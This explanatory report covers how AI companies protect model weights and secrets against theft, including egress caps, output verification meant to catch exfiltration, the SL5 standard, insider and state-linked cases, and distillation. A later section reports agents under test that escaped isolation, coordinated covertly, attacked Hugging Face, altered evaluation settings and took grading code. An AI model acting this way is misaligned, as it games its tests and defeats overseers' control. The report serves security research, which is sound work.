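Most discussions of how to protect model weights use the framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways a thief could get closer to the weights, and RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

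| Type of attack | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, including flaws its maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Back doors in the system that checks identities |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies of the file |
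| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Break-ins, planted devices, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' equipment, code and staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates |

Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. A company can have excellent software security and still lose its weights to a bribed employee or to a thief who finds a poorly guarded spare copy.

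The specialists also rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were out of reach for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. The specialists agreed broadly about the weaker attackers but much less about states. RAND warned that its ratings might understate the danger from states, because most of their advanced operations never become public. A state that already has the tools and access can also use them against another target at little extra cost.

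RAND's five security levels match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, hardware login keys, tests by outside specialists |
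| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | Few central copies, software that makes copying hard, approval by two people, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
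| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip. A layer of defence is independent if it would still hold after all the others failed.

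The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A government that expected a stolen model to change the AI race would presumably give the theft top priority. SL5 is therefore the level that matters in a contest between the United States and China, while SL4 would mainly make the theft require more resources.

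Even SL3 would change daily work at an AI company. Under RAND's benchmark, at most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, and only through a connection that limits what they can take out. Up to 50 can work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 can make copies. Some of the specialists thought the weights could not be secure until the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

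### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model takes up terabytes, far more space than most data that thieves want, such as emails or source code. A company can therefore slow the theft of a model with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) pointed out that such a cap is relatively simple to enforce and would work even if an attacker completely controlled the servers inside.

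The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the cap on outgoing data. Stealing a 3-terabyte file takes 300 days at 10 gigabytes a day, but only three days at 1 terabyte a day. At the higher cap, the thief may finish before anyone has worked out what the alarm means.

The right cap depends on how fast the model loses its value. If Chinese companies are eight months behind, they should reach the stolen model's level by themselves in about eight months, so a theft that takes longer would not help them catch up. For a 3-terabyte file, this means a cap of about 12 gigabytes a day. The cap could be higher if the model's developer were confident of noticing the theft and stopping it halfway.

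These figures assume that the thief needs the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a less precise copy may work nearly as well and a fraction of the model may be enough for some purposes. The cap in the example then falls to 1.2 gigabytes a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates from experiments on much smaller models that compression could shorten a theft from months to days, and recommends hidden watermarks that would let the owner identify a stolen copy. Such caps would also be less effective if companies learned to build equally capable models with far fewer weights.

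A more immediate difficulty is that the cap can't be lower than the amount of data the company sends to its customers. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a blog post by a researcher who works on these defences, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap just above normal traffic would then delay a thief by only about a day. One reader of the post, working from Google's published usage, estimated that each data centre produces 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a model is 1 to 10 terabytes. The middle of both ranges also gives a delay of about a day. Pictures, speech and video would require a much higher cap.

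Another reader objected that somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only the spare capacity kept for busy periods, or a small part of the normal traffic, but would then need much longer than a day. Monitoring therefore makes a careful thief take longer than the minimum time set by the cap.

RAND's benchmark for SL4 is far stricter than any of this. RAND suggests limiting all outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, which is 0.4 gigabytes a day for a 3-terabyte model. If OpenAI's terabyte of daily text were split evenly among ten data centres, each would exceed that limit more than 200 times over. RAND said that the right threshold needed more research, and its specialists argued heatedly about the whole idea. Some considered it an extremely useful defence with little effect on normal use, while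 others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the traffic figures, a strict cap is realistic for a model that only does research inside the company, but not for one that serves the public in the ordinary way.

Researchers are trying to make lower caps practical in two ways. The first is compression. Text is easier to compress than weights, so a company could compress its answers before they leave the protected servers and expand them outside. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that real chatbot conversations could be compressed to about 9% of their original size without losing anything. At that rate, 1 terabyte of daily traffic would fit under a cap of 90 gigabytes, and the 3-terabyte model would take 33 days to leave instead of three.

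The same group tested a more extreme method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026). Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, drafts an answer outside the barrier. The larger Opus answers ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, which takes ten bits, and Haiku uses the answers to revise it. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Customers who pay for the best model would not yet accept that loss in quality. The researchers suggest that companies could eventually put the strictest limits on their most capable models and let weaker ones write out the answers.

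The other approach is to check whether the answers that leave a data centre are genuine. An attacker who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A model's answer follows almost entirely from the weights, the question and a random number, so a separate trusted server can repeat some of the calculations and look for differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper tests the method on models of up to 30 billion weights, which are far smaller than frontier models.

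A later system raises an alarm as soon as the evidence of theft is strong enough, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that it quickly caught the cruder attacks in tests on four models. Some slower and better-informed attacks went unnoticed for at least 250 answers. They leaked so little data that stealing a whole model might take too long to be worthwhile, but they could still leak a small secret.

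None of these methods stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk or misusing a company's process for moving them to a new data centre. RAND therefore combines the cap with guards, searches and a rule that several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy.

### A standard for the highest level

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, completed the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research completely. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in the standard that, at that point, a company earns more by using a model for its own research than by having it answer customers. The standard is voluntary, and each company decides which of its models need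 this protection.

Those models would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay within it in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where the machines run only code that the company has tested and signed in advance. The hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and anything larger would have to travel on encrypted disks. Staff would work in rooms without windows, phones or wireless equipment. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone.

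The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The chips would have to protect a model even from the computer that controls them, which today's commercial products do not fully do. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not design such products to withstand physical attacks. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months. Many of these measures would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer or, as in Veld's variant of *AI 2027*, to let thieves in.

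The restrictions would slow research. Nobody could write and test code interactively inside an enclave, so even a small change to an experiment that uses the weights would have to be tested and signed first. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights could run more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Companies that now spread a training run over several sites might have to stop doing so, or carry updates between sites on disks once a day. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. New data from outside would have to wait for screening, and no existing screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

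A rough calculation shows when such a slowdown would be worth accepting. Suppose the restrictions reduced a company's research speed by a fifth. In the earlier figures for late 2026, the company has a research speed of 2 and a lead of 16 months of ordinary progress. Its speed would fall to 1.6, and it would lose 4.8 months of that progress in a year. A theft would at first eliminate the whole lead. The restrictions would therefore be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of a theft that year by more than 30 percentage points.

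The standard is less attractive to a single company than to the United States as a whole, because the company's closest competitors are American. The 4.8 months are equivalent to 2.4 calendar months at the company's old speed, which is more than the lead that any American company had over the next in early 2026. A company that adopted the standard alone could lose first place in the United States, while its American competitors would also benefit from keeping its model out of China. This is an argument for rules that apply to all the leading companies, or for public money to cover the cost.

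### Why ideas are harder to guard

Even perfect protection for weights would leave the methods used to create them exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to these secret methods, or "insights". Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so even a year's worth of insights would be valuable to a thief.

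An insight can also take up very little data. Dean defines the main secrets of any given month as the 10 kilobytes of text that would most help a competitor, and counts the loss of 1 kilobyte as a successful theft. He says that stealing these secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing 2 terabytes of weights, but his figures imply a factor of two billion. With an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, all 10 kilobytes could leave in a tenth of a second.

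Insights are harder to protect than weights because a company can restrict its weights to a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Researchers can give them away over dinner, at a conference or in a job interview. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including former employees and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists they consulted worried most about human sources, and also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

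The main defence is to divide the information so that nobody knows all of it. At the lower security levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the fourth level, the company would also restrict foreign travel, review what employees post online and search them when they leave secure areas. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or take work home, and some staff might live on site. These rules would especially hamper AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. Most specialists from the intelligence world considered strict physical measures essential, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

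A stolen insight is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to apply it. But it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. China has the engineers and plenty of compute, so a steady supply of insights could help it more in the long run than a single set of weights. Companies still have reason to start with the weights, because they can do more to protect weights than insights, and with less disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

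### What companies have promised and done

Anthropic has published the most specific commitment on theft by outsiders. Its ASL-3 standard, which took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, aims to make the company highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes the list of attackers covered, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The standard covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods, so it excludes a state operation designed specifically to steal from Anthropic. An amendment made just before the standard took effect also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control. The assessment scored Anthropic 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because the company gave a vague estimate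 of the resources it would devote to security and no figure for the protection it had to achieve.

In the same policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI research accelerated dramatically. Cotra has argued that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for that acceleration. If she is right, Anthropic would need that protection now under the 2025 wording. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, so the earlier wording is no longer a reliable guide to its plans.

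Google DeepMind linked its framework to RAND's levels in February 2025. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can automate the work of its research teams. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as hacking and biology. OpenAI had not defined adequate controls for the next category, "Critical", and committed to halting development of any model that reached it until it had done so. Neither company promised protection against a state's top-priority operations.

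The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, publish the weights of many of their best models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights a month after the model itself, so stealing them would have been useful only briefly. Dean expected Chinese companies to spend little on security until 2026 and then to improve it quickly with help from the state, mainly out of fear of American sabotage.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the American companies protect their weights, since publishing the details would help attackers. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 at the end of 2024, mainly because so many employees had access, and thought Google might be at SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and that others were well behind.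 Both estimates are informed guesses, and Thiergart leads an effort to persuade companies to do more.

Dean had forecast that the leading American company would reach SL3 in 2026, but the AI Futures Project did not give it that rating in its August review. By all these estimates, the companies remain below the level designed to stop a state's routine operations.

### Can a company stop a determined state?

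In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think the products then on sale could protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. The specialists it interviewed ranged from those who believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to those who believed no system could seriously obstruct a state's top-priority operation.

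Dean's 2025 forecast includes polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security, a group likely to take the threat seriously. They strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Most thought that SL5 would require government assistance, and there was some agreement that it would have to be a top government priority and would take more than six months. Dean himself forecast that a company could go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months if the government gave the work top priority. He also expected China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States, because China would have concentrated its AI work in one place.

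A government can help a company protect model weights by investigating employees more thoroughly than the company could, sharing secret intelligence about foreign operations, and supplying encryption equipment that only the state and its contractors may use. The SL5 standard tries to come as close as possible to this level of protection without government help, using its own system of clearances and monitoring. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

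Involving the government has drawbacks too. Thiergart considers government security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign citizens in positions that would be hard to fill with Americans. She also thinks that dividing up information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would make research prohibitively slow. Governments don't always keep their own secrets, either, and RAND gives examples of breaches at several American intelligence agencies. Thiergart would prefer companies and the government to design new procedures together.

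SL5 is most plausible for a small number of models that only do research and never serve the public. Such a model can run on an isolated network with a strict limit on how much data can leave, so a thief would need people inside the building. The same protection is much less plausible for a model that answers millions of people every day. SL5 might also come too late, because at the pace estimated earlier, a model like *AI 2027*'s Agent-2 would arrive in 2027, at least a year before the task force hopes to make SL5 available.

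## Breaches, insider theft and state spying at AI companies

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The incidents that have become public involved staff discussions at OpenAI, documents about Google's supercomputers, a supplier's data, access to a restricted model, and the weights of less advanced models. Hackers whom investigators link to China have tried to break into the computers of AI company employees, but the best-documented attempt failed.

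### Why a theft could stay secret

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. For the public to learn of one, the company has to notice it, someone has to trace it to a state, and someone has to disclose it. If each step had an even chance of happening, the public would hear of one theft in eight. An analyst who started with a 20% estimate that some state has stolen a frontier model should then lower it only to 18% after hearing of no thefts. If half of all such thefts became public, the estimate would fall to 11%.

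A company may well notice terabytes of data leaving, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but the stolen model may leave few traces after that. An intelligence service could run it on isolated computers to look for software flaws and never release anything outsiders could examine. Even if a Chinese company released a model that resembled an American one, the resemblance could come from distillation rather than stolen weights.

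Public Chinese models still trail American ones by several months, which is some evidence that the Chinese state has not stolen a leading model and shared it with its companies. Such a theft should have narrowed the gap suddenly at some point. However, an intelligence service could have kept a stolen model for itself without affecting the gap.

The law does not always require a company to report a theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but the US attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that people were surely trying to steal the industry's algorithmic secrets and might be succeeding.

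### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star and based on two people familiar with the incident.

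OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a lone individual with no links to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but that conclusion rested only on the company's own judgement. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the breach.

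It is hard to tell how much the hacker learned. ITPro reported that the breach was not thought to have exposed any algorithms, training data or results. But staff discussions can reveal algorithmic secrets.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the real reason was political. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to the firing and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

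### The engineer who copied Google's supercomputer plans

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that links thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. That month he also began uploading confidential files to his personal Google account. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all, according to The Wire China, a news magazine covering Chinese business.

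Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets in this material. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they concerned the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that coordinates them and a custom network card. The list included no model weights, so the secrets Ding took would help a country build and run large clusters of chips but would not give it a model to run on them.

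Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The copies lacked the authors' names and folder details that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. The software also had to sort through six million uploads and downloads a day.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator phoned him in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it at the office so that he appeared to be there. His laptop's IP address showed that he was in China, but Google did not notice the mismatch.

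A tip from outside Google finally exposed Ding. In November 2023 he had told an audience in Beijing that his new company, Zhisuan, could replicate and upgrade Google's platform. Google heard about the presentation in late December, 19 months after his first uploads, and suspended his access within about an hour. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. If he had promoted his company less openly, he might have left before anyone at Google knew what he had taken.

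In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

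On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The punishment was light, since each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

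The evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state is thin. In November 2023 he discussed a 10 million yuan investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai. He listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer, and he applied to a government talent programme, promising to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. All of this came months after he had uploaded most of the files. The defence pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. On the public evidence, he was an entrepreneur seeking state money rather than an agent under state direction.

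It is unclear whether the files would have been much use in China. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. A defence witness has an obvious interest in that view, but at least one Chinese employer had raised a related doubt years earlier. A recruiter told Ding that the company's technical staff thought Google's infrastructure was so integrated and home-made that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Several leading Chinese investors also turned him down, one of them because he had not explained the technical details well enough.

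The US government has since punished his backers. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the investment firm that had taken a 7% stake in Zhisuan) and three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who engages in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the US government did not have to show that the Chinese government was involved.

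Insiders also take secrets to American competitors, with no state involved. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI.

### Leaked weights, a supplier and unauthorised access

Outsiders have obtained model weights without permission at least twice, in both cases because someone with legitimate access passed them on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link on the internet forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, and said the leaked version was old and watermarked.

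Neither leak involved a state or a frontier model. Both became known because the leakers published the files, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do. Mistral's watermark helped show where the leaked copy of its model came from, but a watermark is useful only if the owner can examine the stolen model.

AI companies also entrust valuable material to suppliers. Mercor hires specialists to produce training material for leading AI developers, so its records can reveal what those developers are trying to teach their models. In spring 2026, hackers got into Mercor through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. An extortion group claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. There is no public evidence that a state took part, although a state could have bought or downloaded the data afterwards.

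In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg reported that they belonged to a private online forum, that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. Details exposed in the Mercor breach reportedly helped them. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

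Anthropic had limited the model to a few trusted organisations, but hobbyists with no known state support got in through one of its suppliers. They could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end their access at any time. The incident still matters for espionage because a foreign intelligence service could have got in the same way and kept quiet about it.

### State-linked hackers

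Hackers who may work for China have targeted employees of AI companies. In May 2024 Proofpoint, a security company, described an email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender asked for help with an AI tool and attached a file that would install SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had sent similar messages to its staff while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said that it had learned of the campaign from an outside source, and that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached employees' work accounts. It did not name a Chinese agency, and a group based in China does not necessarily work for the government. The choice of targets still fits an intelligence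 operation better than ordinary crime, since a criminal would normally want money and would write to far more people.

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it concluded with high confidence that they were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used accounts on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic closed the accounts when it found them. Anthropic could not have cut off a state that had its own copy of the weights, which is one reason to steal a model that is already available to customers.

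American officials and security companies regard China as the main threat. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. In September three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). These assessments make an attempt to steal weights more plausible, but neither is evidence that such an attempt has succeeded.

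Officials have also claimed more than they could prove. After the jury's verdict, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen Google's secrets on behalf of China's government. The judge later found the evidence insufficient to show even that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Officials' assessments still deserve weight because they may draw on secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check that intelligence.

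The most recent reports date from 4 December 2026. The New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to break into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state hackers. Reuters covered both reports in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by the Jerusalem Post, but could not verify either. If the New York Times report is accurate, the hackers broke into networks run by agencies with far more experience of foreign espionage than any AI company.

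Some people who know the companies' defences agree that they are too weak. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets even RAND's third level. Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so its admission is stronger evidence than a critic's estimate.

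### When OpenAI's own agents broke out

In July 2026, AI agents got past OpenAI's defences while the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. No state was behind the attack. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

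Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The incident was an unplanned test of OpenAI's internal barriers. A hacker who took over an employee's account or an agent to steal weights would face some of the same barriers, and in July they were not good enough. A company that gives agents more of its research to do also increases the number of accounts that an intruder could use. A foreign hacker would first have to get in, though, whereas the agents started inside the company with computing power it had given them. The computers that hold grading code may also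 be less well protected than those that hold weights.

### Beijing's denials and its own fears

The Chinese government has consistently denied accusations of cyberespionage. These denials are weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, because governments rarely admit to spying. When American companies and officials complained about distillation, Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, September 2026).

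China also has reason to fear espionage. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) showed that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, which now makes most of China's AI chips, years before the current AI race. Newspapers reported in 2014 that the NSA had copied internal emails and the source code of some Huawei products.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database contained users' conversations and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Nobody has shown that an intelligence service found the database first, although one could have with ordinary scanning tools.

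The Chinese authorities have responded partly by restricting travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits make leaks less likely, but they also stop Chinese researchers from learning from American colleagues in person.

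Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reported in July that the Chinese government was weighing a national security law against AI theft and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their technology. These broader measures would protect unreleased models, training data and algorithmic secrets, but could do little for the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

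Chinese officials are also worried about what American models can do. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His ministry runs both foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. An agency that considers a model this dangerous has a motive to obtain a copy, if only to learn how to defend against it.

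### The cases by asset and state link

In the table, a link to a state is strong if the affected company publicly attributed the operation to that state with high confidence, and moderate if the company suspected a group based in that country. It is weak if the person involved had contacts with state bodies but was not proven to have acted on their instructions.

| Asset | Case | Who acted | How it came to light | Link to a state |
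|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown person | Posted online | None known |
| Weights | Mistral's older model, 2024 | Customer's employee | Posted online | None known |
| Access | Hacking with Claude, 2025 | Group using Anthropic's service | Anthropic's investigation | Strong (China) |
| Access | Claude Mythos, 2026 | Members of a private online forum | Press report | None known |
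| Secrets | OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Hacker, probably a private individual | Press report, over a year later | None known |
| Secrets | Google's supercomputer designs, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Tip from outside | Weak (China) |
| Secrets | xAI's files, 2025 (alleged) | Former employee | Company's lawsuit | None known |
| Secrets | OpenAI's grading code, 2026 | OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI's account | None |
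| Data | Mercor, 2026 | Criminal hackers | Hackers' claim and company's confirmation | None known |
| Nothing known | Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | SweetSpecter | Outside source | Moderate (China) |

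## Copying American models through their answers

A Chinese company can learn from any American model on sale by training its own model on the answers, without breaking into the company that made it. American companies and agencies have described this practice, called distillation, in far more detail than any attempt to steal weights. Distillation also makes theft less valuable, because a company that can cheaply copy a model's skills has less to gain from stealing the model.

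### How one model learns from another

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy it must first get access through a reseller or by opening accounts under false pretences. The developer then writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, and sends thousands of variations. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It can also ask Claude to write practice tasks or grade the developer's model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude for grading.

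Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that copying a model through its answers is cruder than the 2015 method that gave distillation its name. In that method, the student model learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. If the teacher gave one word a 60% chance of coming next and another 35%, the student learned both figures. A customer sees only the word the model chose. A thief with the model's weights can read all the probabilities, and so could distil it more efficiently than any customer could.

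The most valuable text is often the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which many developers hide from customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields a plausible reconstruction rather than the hidden original. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a more direct route through a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Xint's demonstration is not evidence that a Chinese company used the flaw.

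| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | Some of the model's skills, in a model of its own | The model itself |
| Models within reach | Those that outsiders can query | Any model the thief can get to, released or not |
| Hidden reasoning | Only through tricks or flaws | All of it |
| Access | Ends when the developer closes the accounts | Permanent |
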